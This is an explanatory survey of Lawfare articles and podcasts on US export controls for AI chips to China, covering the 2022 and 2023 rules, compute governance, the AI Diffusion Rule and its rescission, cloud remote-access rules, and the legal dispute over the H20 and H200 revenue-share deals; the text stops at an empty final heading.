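# Lawfare's coverage of AI chip export controls

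## How the 2022 and 2023 chip rules work, and the case for them in Lawfare

Lawfare is an American online publication on law and national security, which the Lawfare Institute publishes in cooperation with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. It runs signed articles and podcasts. Its contributors on AI chips include former officials, think-tank researchers and law students. AI chips are processors for the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models. Since October 2022 the United States has required a license to sell the most powerful of these chips to China, and Lawfare's contributors have explained and debated the policy.

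In late 2022, Kannan and Rizvi (2022) explained the first rule in plain language in *What's in the Commerce Department's Recent Export Controls*. Vishnu Kannan was then a second-year student at Stanford Law School, and Mubashar Rizvi was a graduate student at Oxford. Three weeks later, Rasser and Wolf (2022) defended the rule in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*. Martijn Rasser, a former CIA officer, directed the technology program at the Center for a New American Security. Kevin Wolf had run export administration at the Commerce Department from 2010 to 2017 and was by then a partner at the law firm Akin Gump.

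The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the chip controls. In practice, a control requires a company to get a license from BIS before shipping a listed item to a listed destination. For the strongest chips bound for China, BIS adopted a "presumption of denial", under which it refuses an application unless there is a strong reason to grant it. The looser alternative is case-by-case review. Most of the main steps below come from the timeline in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

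- October 2022: BIS required licenses to sell China advanced AI chips, computers containing them and certain tools for making advanced chips.
- January 2023: BIS extended those controls to Macau.
- October 2023: BIS rewrote the chip thresholds to catch models that Nvidia had redesigned for China, and widened the list of countries.
- October 2024: BIS opened its "validated end user" program, which approves trusted buyers in advance, to data centers around the world.
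- December 2024: BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory (the stacked memory that feeds data to AI chips) and more chipmaking tools, and put 140 more organizations on its Entity List of restricted foreign buyers.
- January 2025: BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, whose rescission it announced in May.
- August 2025: BIS approved sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China on terms that gave the US government 15 percent of the proceeds.
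- September 2025: BIS struck the Chinese plants of Samsung and SK Hynix from the validated end user program, effective at the end of the year.
- January 2026: BIS moved chips of roughly the power of Nvidia's H200 from the presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

### The October 2022 rule, step by step

At the end of August 2022, BIS notified Nvidia and its rival AMD that it was restricting sales of their high-end chips to China, according to *The United States Announces Export Controls* (2023), a legal note for the American Society of International Law. The general rule followed on October 7.

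The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) rests mainly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Kannan and Rizvi write that Congress's purposes in that law included curbing weapons of mass destruction, keeping American military superiority, protecting human rights and preserving US leadership in science. ECRA also exempts the Bureau (BIS) from the usual duty to propose a rule and hear comments before it takes effect, so the 2022 rule came into force in stages between October 7 and 21, and BIS took comments afterwards.

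BIS justified the rule by citing China's military modernization (nuclear and hypersonic weapons design, faster battlefield decisions) and its use of AI to surveil its citizens. Kannan and Rizvi explain that existing controls on what US persons may do generally applied only when they knew their work served a prohibited use. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" makes civilian technology available to the military, so an exporter can rarely tell where a chip will end up. Largely for this reason, BIS controlled the chip itself, regardless of who in China wants to buy it.

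To do this, BIS added entries to the Commerce Control List, its catalogue of goods with both civilian and military uses. One covers chips above a set performance level, another covers computers that contain them, and others cover related software and technology. Shipping these items to China, or transferring them between holders there, requires a license. BIS expected the entries to bring in 1,600 more applications a year, most of which it would review with a presumption of denial.

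A list like this would have achieved little alone, because factories in Asia make the chips and, as Rasser and Wolf point out, no other country controlled them. BIS dealt with that through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. To be covered, an item must come directly from specified US technology or software, or from a plant whose major equipment does. The seller must also know that the item is going to a specified destination or use.

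Selling a top Nvidia chip to a buyer in Shanghai requires a US license even if the chip never enters the United States, because TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes it with American machines. Every chip factory uses at least some US equipment, so Rasser and Wolf conclude that the rule covers every such chip in the world.

Supercomputers have their own foreign direct product rule. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic meters). A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. The rule is based on end use, so many components far below the chip threshold still need a license if the exporter knows they will go into such a machine in China.

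BIS also tightened the terms for 28 Chinese organizations that it had put on the Entity List between 2015 and 2021. They include the National University of Defense Technology, seven national supercomputing centers and the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii. Sending them anything under US jurisdiction already required a license, and the new rule extended that jurisdiction to many foreign-made goods whenever one of the 28 takes part in the deal. By Kannan and Rizvi's count, license applications for 23 of them face the presumption of denial.

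The remaining provisions concern China's ability to make such chips at home. BIS listed certain machines that deposit thin layers of material on silicon wafers, and it required a license for any item under US jurisdiction that an exporter knows is bound for a plant making advanced chips. According to Rasser and Wolf, these are logic chips at 16/14 nanometers or smaller (the figure labels a manufacturing generation, and smaller is newer), NAND flash memory with 128 layers or more, and DRAM at 18 nanometers or less.

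US persons, including companies, now needed a license to service machines at such plants or arrange deliveries to them, even if US export controls didn't cover the goods. The legal reasoning is a deliberate stretch. ECRA lets BIS control Americans' support for weapons of mass destruction, and BIS treated help with advanced chipmaking in China as possible support for such weapons.

A temporary general license gave supply chains some relief. Until April 7, 2023, it let companies from outside China and other countries of concern keep assembling and testing controlled chips in China for customers elsewhere.

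### From a sliding scale to the largest possible lead

Three weeks before the rule, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan had explained the thinking behind it. Under the old "sliding scale" approach, the United States tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. Sullivan now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. Kannan and Rizvi called the change a phase shift and expected it to spread beyond semiconductors. They cited Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, who said he would bet on similar controls in areas such as biotechnology.

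On a sliding scale, officials raise the permitted performance as each new generation of chips arrives, so China stays the same distance behind. If they leave the threshold where it is while Nvidia's products improve, the gap grows every year. Rasser and Wolf similarly describe the aim for chipmaking as freezing China's capabilities in place. In their reading, the administration had come to see the existence of advanced chipmaking in China as a security risk, regardless of who used the chips or for what.

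### Why then, and why without the allies

Critics argued that 2022 was too early for a ban. The computing power used in the final training run of a leading AI model was doubling about every ten months, a rate that multiplies it more than fivefold in two years. A ban in 2024 would therefore hurt Chinese developers far more than a ban in 2022. By acting early, the critics said, Washington would use its leverage for little gain and give China time to adapt.

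Rasser and Wolf doubted that the future leverage was real. A rival's technology is hard to forecast, especially when the rival hides its progress and joint research is declining. The cost of computing also gives researchers a strong reason to find methods that need less of it, such as transfer learning, which needs little data, and systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning. Chinese developers could also rent computing power abroad, which no US or allied control prevented.

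Rasser and Wolf's points about cheaper methods and rented computing support their case less than they intend. If either can substitute for chips, a chip ban will become less effective no matter when it begins. That is a reason to start early only if the controls do enough good in the meantime.

Their positive case is stronger. Nvidia was just releasing the H100, a large improvement on the A100, the previous market leader. China depended entirely on foreign machines for advanced chipmaking, and companies in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States held 90 percent of the supply. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave a practical reason for haste in its revision a year later, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), writing that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key machines and stockpile parts.

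Rasser and Wolf gave their highest praise to the control on US persons, which they called a "quiet masterstroke". A ban on selling machines affects future production lines, but chipmaking tools are notoriously temperamental, so withdrawing the people who maintain them affects lines that are already running. Many of the engineers and executives behind China's progress were US persons. The Dutch toolmaker ASML and the Chinese toolmaker Naura took such staff off servicing and development work shortly after the announcement. The American Society of International Law note reports many resignations and reassignments, and a 40 percent fall in China's imports of chipmaking equipment in November 2022.

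Dutch and Japanese engineers and their employers, however, could carry on as before. Rasser and Wolf thought that Tokyo Electron of Japan and ASM International of the Netherlands could build substitutes for the restricted American tools within months, which would have let Chinese factories resume production as early as 2023. The Dutch government saw only an indirect threat in tools used overwhelmingly for commercial products. It also had money at stake, since ASM International expected the US rule to cut its China sales by 40 percent and ASML earned nearly 15 percent of its revenue in China. The Japanese government was more sympathetic but had no incentive to act before the Dutch did. The unilateral US rule was therefore partly an attempt to show good faith, since American toolmakers lost sales first.

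### What the allies and Beijing did

The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached the deal in late January 2023, as early as Rasser and Wolf had hoped, but carrying it out was slower. According to War on the Rocks, an online defense magazine, Japan's rules began in July 2023 and the Dutch rules on January 1, 2024, almost a year after the agreement.

Within that year, China produced a more advanced chip than the rule was meant to allow. In September 2023, Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone turned out to contain a 7-nanometer processor made by SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the controls from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), explains how SMIC made it. SMIC lacked the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns, so it used older deep ultraviolet machines and split each pattern into several coarser exposures,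 as TSMC had done for its own early 7-nanometer chips. Buying those older machines broke no US rule at the time.

Washington was partly at fault. Fuller (2023), in *Tech War or Phony War?*, found that American licensing for chipmaking equipment was surprisingly loose after October 2022 and that the setbacks to China's advanced chipmaking were smaller than people had first expected. Fuller adds that China had made little progress in replacing the foreign machines, so it did depend on them, as Rasser and Wolf had said. Rasser and Wolf had also said that implementation and allied engagement mattered most, and both fell short in the first year. Their forecast that the administration would "largely achieve its stated objectives" still looks too confident.

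Washington then relied less on persuasion. In October 2023 it claimed jurisdiction over certain foreign lithography machines with any American content, but exempted exporting countries that had equivalent controls. Rhodium Group's *All In* described the measure as aimed at ASML's sales to Chinese foundries. The US-persons control also had a loophole. According to CSIS, a toolmaker could sell an advanced Chinese plant a machine it could not ship from the United States, if it built the machine overseas and kept US persons out of the sale and servicing. BIS addressed this in December 2024.

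China first responded formally with a complaint at the World Trade Organization in December 2022. Rasser and Wolf had expected it to harass businesspeople, increase industrial espionage and try to draw allies such as Germany and South Korea away from the United States. They thought limits on rare earths were unlikely because these would be "highly escalatory". They were wrong about this. China later put export controls on gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, and in 2025, during a tariff dispute, on rare-earth magnets.

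China's restrictions on magnets worked as leverage. According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS dropped a recent license requirement for chip-design software in July 2025 after China agreed to resume licensing magnets for US companies. Chinese regulators also opened an antitrust investigation of Nvidia in December 2024. The 2022 article discusses at length what the United States might lose by waiting, but gives much less attention to the leverage China held.

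### The A800 and the October 2023 revision

Rasser and Wolf did identify the weak point in the chip threshold. In November 2022 Nvidia had announced the A800, which calculates about as fast as the A100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. They wrote that it was worth watching whether such a chip could still train leading models.

The A800 was legal because the 2022 rule required a license only for chips that both scored 4,800 or more for processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The second condition is there because developers train a large model across thousands of chips, which must constantly pass results to one another, so slow links leave processors idle. Nvidia cut the A800's link to 400 gigabytes a second and did not change the processor.

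Within a year, BIS decided that this was not enough of a handicap because, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, the chips still on sale allowed training very close to the cutting edge. CSIS later wrote that BIS had put too much weight on link speed, which chipmakers could understate or leave adjustable after sale, and too little on what a buyer can do with many weaker chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek later used the H800, the similarly reduced version of the H100, for its language model.

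The 2023 rule drops link speed. Its main measure is total processing performance, which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Nvidia lists the A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its total processing performance is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The other measure is performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimeters (leaving out any part made with older, flat transistors). The A100 measures 826 square millimeters, so its performance density is about 6.0.

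A chip is in the stricter category if it scores 4,800 or more, or if it scores 1,600 or more with a density of at least 5.92. The lower category covers chips with a density below 5.92 that either score from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, or score 1,600 or more with a density of at least 3.2. For data-center chips in the lower category, an exporter could notify BIS, and the government had 25 days to let the sale proceed or require a license.

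CSIS describes the change as a cut in the threshold from 4,800 to 1,600, but the rule keeps 4,800 for chips of any density and applies 1,600 only to chips that also meet a density test.

| Chip | Total processing performance | Link speed (GB/s) | Performance density | Above the 2022 thresholds? | Above the 2023 thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
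| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

The density test is meant to block another workaround, which is splitting a powerful chip into smaller ones. If Nvidia divided the A100's design in half and sold the halves as separate chips, each would score 2,496, far below 4,800, and a buyer could wire up twice as many. But halving the area along with the performance leaves the density at 6.0, so each half would still need a license. Nvidia would have to divide the design into quarters, scoring 1,248 each, to avoid the requirement.

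The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also restricted purchases through third countries. Its press release for the package, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, announced a worldwide license requirement for any buyer whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A Chinese company therefore cannot legally order the chips through a foreign branch without a license. The package also added 13 more Chinese entities, all involved in developing advanced chips, to the Entity List.

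Nvidia responded with the H20, which it announced in November 2023. The chip performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 2,368 (148 times 16), just under the lower category's threshold of 2,400. Its density of about 2.9 is just under the alternative limit of 3.2. Its links are faster than the A100's, which the rules allowed because they no longer limited link speed. It also has fast memory, which neither measure counts but which matters a great deal for running a finished model.

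In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned chip designers that if they redesigned a chip to get around a cut-off while keeping it useful for AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." BIS first required a license for the H20 about sixteen months later, in the spring of 2025.

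## Governing AI through computing power: the AI Diffusion Rule and cloud access

The 2022 and 2023 rules restricted which chips Chinese companies could buy. They did little to limit how many chips a company in Malaysia could buy, or to stop a Chinese developer from renting time on those chips over the internet. Washington's attempts to address both problems draw on compute governance, the idea of steering how AI is developed and used by controlling computing power ("compute"), or just by knowing who has it.

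In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) make a mainly practical case to Lawfare's readers for governing AI through computing power. Lennart Heim and Markus Anderljung worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research non-profit in Oxford, and Haydn Belfield at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They argue that developers build AI from data, algorithms and compute, and that compute is the easiest of the three for a government to control.

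### What makes compute governable

Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialized chips in data centers that use a great deal of electricity, so it is hard to hide (detectability). A government can also keep chips away from someone, which is much harder to do with a dataset or an algorithm (excludability). Engineers can measure a chip's speed and its links to other chips, so regulators can write numerical rules (quantifiability). Finally, a handful of companies, and sometimes only one, dominate each of the main steps in making the chips.

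Heim and colleagues see three uses for this. One is visibility into who is building what. Governments could require cloud companies to identify their large customers, as banks do. An operator can often tell training from inference (running a finished model) without looking at anyone's data, because a cluster serving customers constantly exchanges internet traffic, while a training cluster mostly reads data stored on site.

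Governments can also allocate computing power. The US government already gives researchers computing time through a pilot program, the National AI Research Resource, and could direct more of it to fields such as public health or clean energy.

The last is enforcement. The authors suggest exporting chips that can connect at high speed to only a small number of other chips, which would work for smaller jobs but not the largest training runs. Nobody made such chips in 2024. The 2022 limit on link speed was a cruder version of the same idea. A more speculative proposal would require several parties to give cryptographic approval before a risky training run, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them.

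Governments had also begun to use training compute to decide which models to regulate. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act put extra duties on models above 10^25. In March 2024 no existing model exceeded the American threshold and three or four exceeded the European one, but those counts are now out of date. By one estimate, the compute used to train notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010. At that pace, a tenfold increase, the gap between the two thresholds, takes about 20 months.

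### The authors' own objections, and DeepSeek

Heim and colleagues concede that compute governance may weaken over time, because researchers keep finding ways to reach a given capability with less computing power. A project that once needed a conspicuous data center eventually fits into an ordinary one. If more compute keeps producing better models, the best ones will still come from the few developers with the most chips, and a government can regulate those developers. But a government that wants to keep a particular dangerous capability out of everyone's hands can only delay its spread.

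Less than a year later, in December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that tested this argument. The next month, Heim discussed it with Janet Egan, a senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security, and host Kevin Frazier on the Lawfare Daily podcast episode *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Egan cited reports that DeepSeek had trained V3 on about 2,000 Nvidia H800 chips for about $6 million, a tiny sum by American standards. She expected American developers to adopt similar methods and still have more chips. Heim thought the efficiency gain might fit the long-run trend. He also said that newer models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 perform better when they "think" for longer, which takes compute every time someone uses them. A country short of chips might therefore train a good model but struggle to run it for many people.

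Heim's reply is a better defense of limits on chips than of training thresholds. A training threshold of 10^26 operations doesn't count the compute a model uses to answer, so a model below the threshold can outperform one above it by using more compute per answer. DeepSeek is also an imperfect test of the chip controls, because the 2022 rule allowed Nvidia to sell the H800 to China. V3 is therefore much stronger evidence of what a skilled team can do with 2,000 good chips than of what it could do without them.

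Compute thresholds also work poorly for small specialized models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 needed. A threshold low enough to catch a dangerous biological model of that size would also catch many harmless ones. Heim and colleagues conclude that compute governance suits risks that come from a few very large models.

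They consider the political dangers at least as serious. Monitoring gives more people access to private and commercial information. Whoever controls a large share of the world's compute gains economic and political power, which officials might abuse and companies might try to capture. They would therefore leave small-scale and non-AI computing alone, and check only customers who buy large amounts of cloud computing directly. They would restrict people in advance only where the possible harm is too great to compensate afterwards. They also want regular reviews of the thresholds, judicial review, protection for whistleblowers, and a public notice and comment period before rules take effect, which the 2022 chip rule lacked.

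### How the AI Diffusion Rule would have worked

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the most ambitious use of compute governance so far on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have required exporters to get a license to send the most powerful AI chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on the buyer's country, the number of chips and the buyer's security.

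Companies from 18 allies, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could generally keep buying without a license if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. BIS kept the presumption of denial for China, Macau and countries under a US arms embargo. The main change was for all other countries, including Poland, Switzerland, India and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Most countries in this group had faced no license requirement before.

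BIS set the limits for this middle group in total processing performance, the measure from the 2023 rule. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The basic cap for a country was 790 million for 2025 through 2027 combined, or about 50,000 H100s.

| Limit for the middle group | Total processing performance | Roughly, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
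| One buyer, per year, without a license | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| One country whose government gave security assurances | up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One approved operator in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| One approved operator in one country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

Chips belonging to approved data-center operators did not count toward the country cap, so a country could host more chips than its cap suggested. By 2027 a single approved operator could have held more than six times its host country's basic cap. To be approved, an operator had to meet security requirements and disclose its ties to the Chinese government and military. BIS set the operators' limits about 12 months, or one generation, behind the clusters it thought the most advanced models would need.

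Cloud companies from the United States and its closest allies could apply for a single approval covering most of the world. Approved companies could place no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power outside those countries, and no more than 7 percent in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

The rule was also the first US export control on model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can copy the model and send it anywhere at once. BIS controlled only weights that developers keep private, from models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Heim said no publicly known model had yet reached that level. Foreign customers could still use American models over the internet.

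### The argument over the rule

On the podcast with Frazier, both guests broadly supported the rule, largely because it put the terms of access in writing, where foreign companies could read them. Since October 2023 BIS had required licenses for chips going to the Gulf states and had agreed on the conditions in private. The best-known case was a plan by Microsoft and G42, an AI company in the UAE, to build data centers there. Egan noted that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had been closely involved in setting the terms, which no official could do for every deal in the world.

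Heim thought most countries would hardly notice the caps, since few planned to spend billions of dollars on a cluster of 100,000 chips. Egan didn't think the practical effect was all that mattered. She said governments usually use their leverage over a supply chain in private, whereas the United States was publicly ranking sovereign countries by how much it trusted them. The rule split the European Union's members between the top and middle groups, and the European Commission objected that this broke up the single market. Heim, too, criticized BIS for not telling countries how to move up to a higher group.

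The most consequential criticism was that China would supply whatever the United States withheld. Republican Senator Ted Cruz went further and predicted the end of American dominance in AI. Heim replied with evidence from early 2025. Huawei's best chip on the market was about four years behind Nvidia's. He found two models trained on Huawei's chips among the about 250 with known hardware in a database kept by the research group Epoch AI. A colleague who looked for data centers abroad with Chinese chips found few.

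This is good evidence that Chinese chips were uncompetitive at the time, but it comes from a market in which most countries could buy as many Nvidia chips as they liked, so it is weaker evidence of what a large buyer would do after reaching a cap. Egan's comparison with critical minerals has a similar weakness. She said the United States and its partners have complained for years about depending on China for minerals but have done little about it, so other countries would probably not pay to replace American chips either. But China was still selling the minerals for most of that time. Heim cautioned that the evidence should be rechecked every six months to a year.

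Other critics doubted that the government could enforce the rule. The United States Studies Centre, at the University of Sydney, lists vague language and limited enforceability among the complaints from industry, allies and experts. Egan also worried about enforcement, because BIS was already short of money and now had to police exports to most of the world. Heim thought the rule would favor the largest cloud companies, which already met most of the security requirements that smaller rivals would struggle to meet.

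The defenders' best argument was that the Diffusion Rule made it harder for middlemen to pass chips to China. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains that a non-Chinese company could usually buy controlled chips without a license and then pass them on. CSIS judged that the Diffusion Rule and a companion rule for chip factories closed most such loopholes. The critics had no equally complete alternative.

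### Rescinded in May 2025, removed in November 2026

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. According to the law firm Steptoe, the administration argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries, and it promised a replacement. In *Trump Administration Discards Proposed Framework for Preventing Diversion of AI Tech* (2025), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favors tough policies on China, criticized the rule as too rigid for allies but warned that without it, China would probably exploit the existing gaps.

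Egan had expected President Trump to bargain country by country, and the administration did signal an interest in chip deals between governments. In a second analysis, Steptoe saw such deals as good for growth but warned that differing terms would make it easier to divert chips to China. These deals also bring back the private bargaining that Egan and Heim had hoped to replace.

The rule formally remained in place after the May announcement, but BIS declined to enforce it for 18 months, and companies could not be sure which parts still mattered. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that on May 31, 2026, BIS had to clarify that its 2023 license requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad still applied.

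The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed the rescission on November 19, 2026, when its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. The country caps, the limits on operators and the control on model weights no longer apply. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) that an exception for companies that make and assemble chips remains, as does the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

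The replacement is much narrower. BIS restored the earlier license requirements, which puts Gulf buyers back roughly where they were in 2024. It also extended the requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher than normal risk that chips will end up with unauthorized users. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt in those five countries if the exporter reports the shipments. This exemption keeps the Diffusion Rule's preference for American cloud companies over local ones, a feature Heim had praised.

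### Renting instead of buying

Most of the November rule is about the cloud. Rasser and Wolf observed in 2022 that Chinese developers could rent computing power abroad. Export controls had long allowed this, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export controls, and confirmed this in 2014. A developer in Shenzhen who sends a job to a server in Malaysia receives the results, but no chip crosses a border.

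Washington approached the problem slowly. In January 2024 BIS proposed that American cloud companies monitor their customers and report large training runs. Welch (2024), in *Can BIS Control the Cloud?*, described the plan as one of the first big steps under Biden's executive order. Two months later, Heim and colleagues backed such customer checks. The Diffusion Rule went a little further by requiring buyers in allied countries to certify that they would not rent out enough computing power for companies from non-allied countries to train a model covered by the weights control.

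When the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS warned that exporters might need a license for chips used to train models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the warning applied even if the training ran through a cloud provider. Renting out computing power for ordinary commercial use stayed legal and became a business. The Singapore-based company Megaspeed, for example, supplies Chinese companies with computing power from data centers in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia.

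In August 2025, Egan argued for renting chips to China instead of selling them. A provider can cut off a customer who rents, but a seller cannot take back a chip that is already in a Chinese data center. However, a rented chip trains a model just as well as one the developer owns, and the developer keeps the model after the lease ends. Renting therefore preserves American leverage but does little to slow Chinese AI, unless the provider limits how much computing power each customer can use and verifies who the customer really is.

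Many in Congress wanted to close the route entirely. In 2025 Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that Lawler told Congress the cloud gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions. The House passed the bill 369 to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. It has not become law and will lapse if the Senate does not act before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

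BIS acted first, with a rule released on November 16, 2026. Exporters need a license if they know that advanced chips will go to an overseas data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in, or owned from, China or another embargoed country. The rule defines "significant" as a total processing performance above 12 million, either at one site or across sites that work together as a single system. That is about 760 H100s, well under half of what DeepSeek reportedly used for V3. The requirement also applies when a data center takes on such customers after the chips have arrived. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

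The threshold is low enough to catch a serious training run, but a Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts of computing power at several unconnected sites. Slow links between the sites would make this a poor way to train a large model, but the company could still run a finished one. BIS also wrote the rule to cover exports to overseas data centers, so on its face a Chinese customer can still rent chips that never left the United States. Lawler's bill targets remote access itself and could cover that case too.

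BIS will also review applications case by case. Sales of the strongest chips to China remain under a presumption of denial, so renting those chips is formally less restricted than buying them, a weak version of what Egan proposed. In practice, access will depend on how many licenses BIS grants. Data centers that already had Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue the service. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's legal claims about those existing arrangements contestable.

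## Selling chips to China in exchange for payment: the legal and strategic dispute

When President Biden left office in January 2025, Nvidia could still sell its H20 chip to China without a license, although his officials had argued fiercely over whether to ban it. In April, after China answered new US tariffs with limits on critical minerals, the Trump administration told Nvidia it now needed a license and implied that the government would refuse one. In July the administration said it would grant the licenses after all. In August the Financial Times reported that Nvidia and AMD would pay the US government 15 percent of their revenue from the sales. President Trump confirmed the deal, saying he had asked for 20 percent and settled for 15.

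Alan Rozenshtein, Lawfare's research director, discussed the deal a few days later on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast that Lawfare produces with the University of Texas School of Law (Rozenshtein, Egan and colleagues, 2025). His guests were Janet Egan, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Peter Harrell, who had worked on international economics in Biden's White House. None of the guests defended the deal, so the best case for the sales comes from elsewhere.

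### Harrell's legal objections

Harrell cautioned that the terms were not public. Nvidia might, for instance, have promised to spend the money on American factories. He assumed, as press reports suggested, that the payment was a condition of the license.

On that assumption, Harrell thought the deal was probably illegal under ECRA, the main export control statute. Under 50 U.S.C. 4815(c), "no fee may be charged in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application. He found it very hard to reconcile a 15 percent charge with that sentence.

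Harrell then cited Article I, Section 9 of the Constitution, which forbids any "Tax or Duty" on "Articles exported from any State". Rozenshtein, who taught constitutional law, admitted that he hadn't known the clause existed. The ban grew out of colonial anger at British taxes on American exports, and Harrell knew of no earlier attempt to tax exports on a large scale. Arms exporters pay the State Department about $4,000 a year to register, but that fee is small and tied to the cost of the paperwork.

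Harrell also explained how he would defend the government. TSMC makes the H20 in Taiwan, so the chips are arguably not exported from any American state. Nvidia's design does leave the United States, but a design is arguably not an "article". He thought a challenger should probably win anyway. The point about Taiwan has some support. In a later Lawfare article, *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, Dong (2026) notes that some cases limit the clause to goods shipped from American soil and that the Supreme Court has not directly decided the question. Neither defense addresses ECRA's ban on fees, so that ban is the simpler objection.

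Finding a plaintiff to challenge the payment arrangement is difficult. Federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires a concrete injury from the act in question. Nvidia had to choose between 85 percent of its China revenue and none of it, so it had little reason to sue. Harrell thought another company would probably have to apply for a license and receive the same demand before it could sue. He expected a lawsuit only if the administration extended the charge to other exports, as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had suggested it might.

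Harrell added that the payment did nothing for national security, because giving the government a share of the revenue doesn't make the chip less useful to the Chinese military. The government could instead have required a weaker chip or checks on its users. He thought Trump had already decided that the sales were safe and then saw a chance to raise money.

Winter-Levy thought the government's share of Nvidia's H20 sales was far too small to justify the risk, but he miscalculated it. He told listeners that Nvidia had lost $15 or $16 billion in H20 sales and that the government's share was about $600 million. Fifteen percent of $15 billion is $2.25 billion, nearly four times his figure, and the Tax Policy Center cites a Wall Street estimate of about $2 billion. His argument still holds, because even the larger amount is tiny relative to the federal budget.

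### The H200 rule of January 2026

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in return for 25 percent of the sales revenue. The H200 has faster memory than the H100 and the same processing performance, which is more than six times that of the H20. On January 13, 2026, BIS released a rule to carry out the decision, and Trump signed a tariff proclamation the next day.

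*U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (Flanagan, Strosnider and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions for selling chips to China. BIS reviews an application case by case if the chip's total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The processing power shipped to China may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to American users of the same chip since its launch. The exporter must also certify that the sales won't delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers need, and that the buyers screen their own users. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, or a representative sample of them, before export.

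The lenient review applies only to exports from the United States. An application to ship the same chips to China directly from Taiwan still faces the presumption of denial. Nvidia therefore has to bring the chips into the United States first and pay a 25 percent import tariff.

The tariff covers chips in two narrow performance bands. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), which Egan co-wrote at the Center for a New American Security, found that only the H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify under the rule and fall within those bands. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) lists the exemptions, which include chips for American data centers, research, startups, repairs and public agencies. In practice, the tariff falls on chips that pass through the United States on their way to foreign customers.

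### Whether the tariff answers the objections

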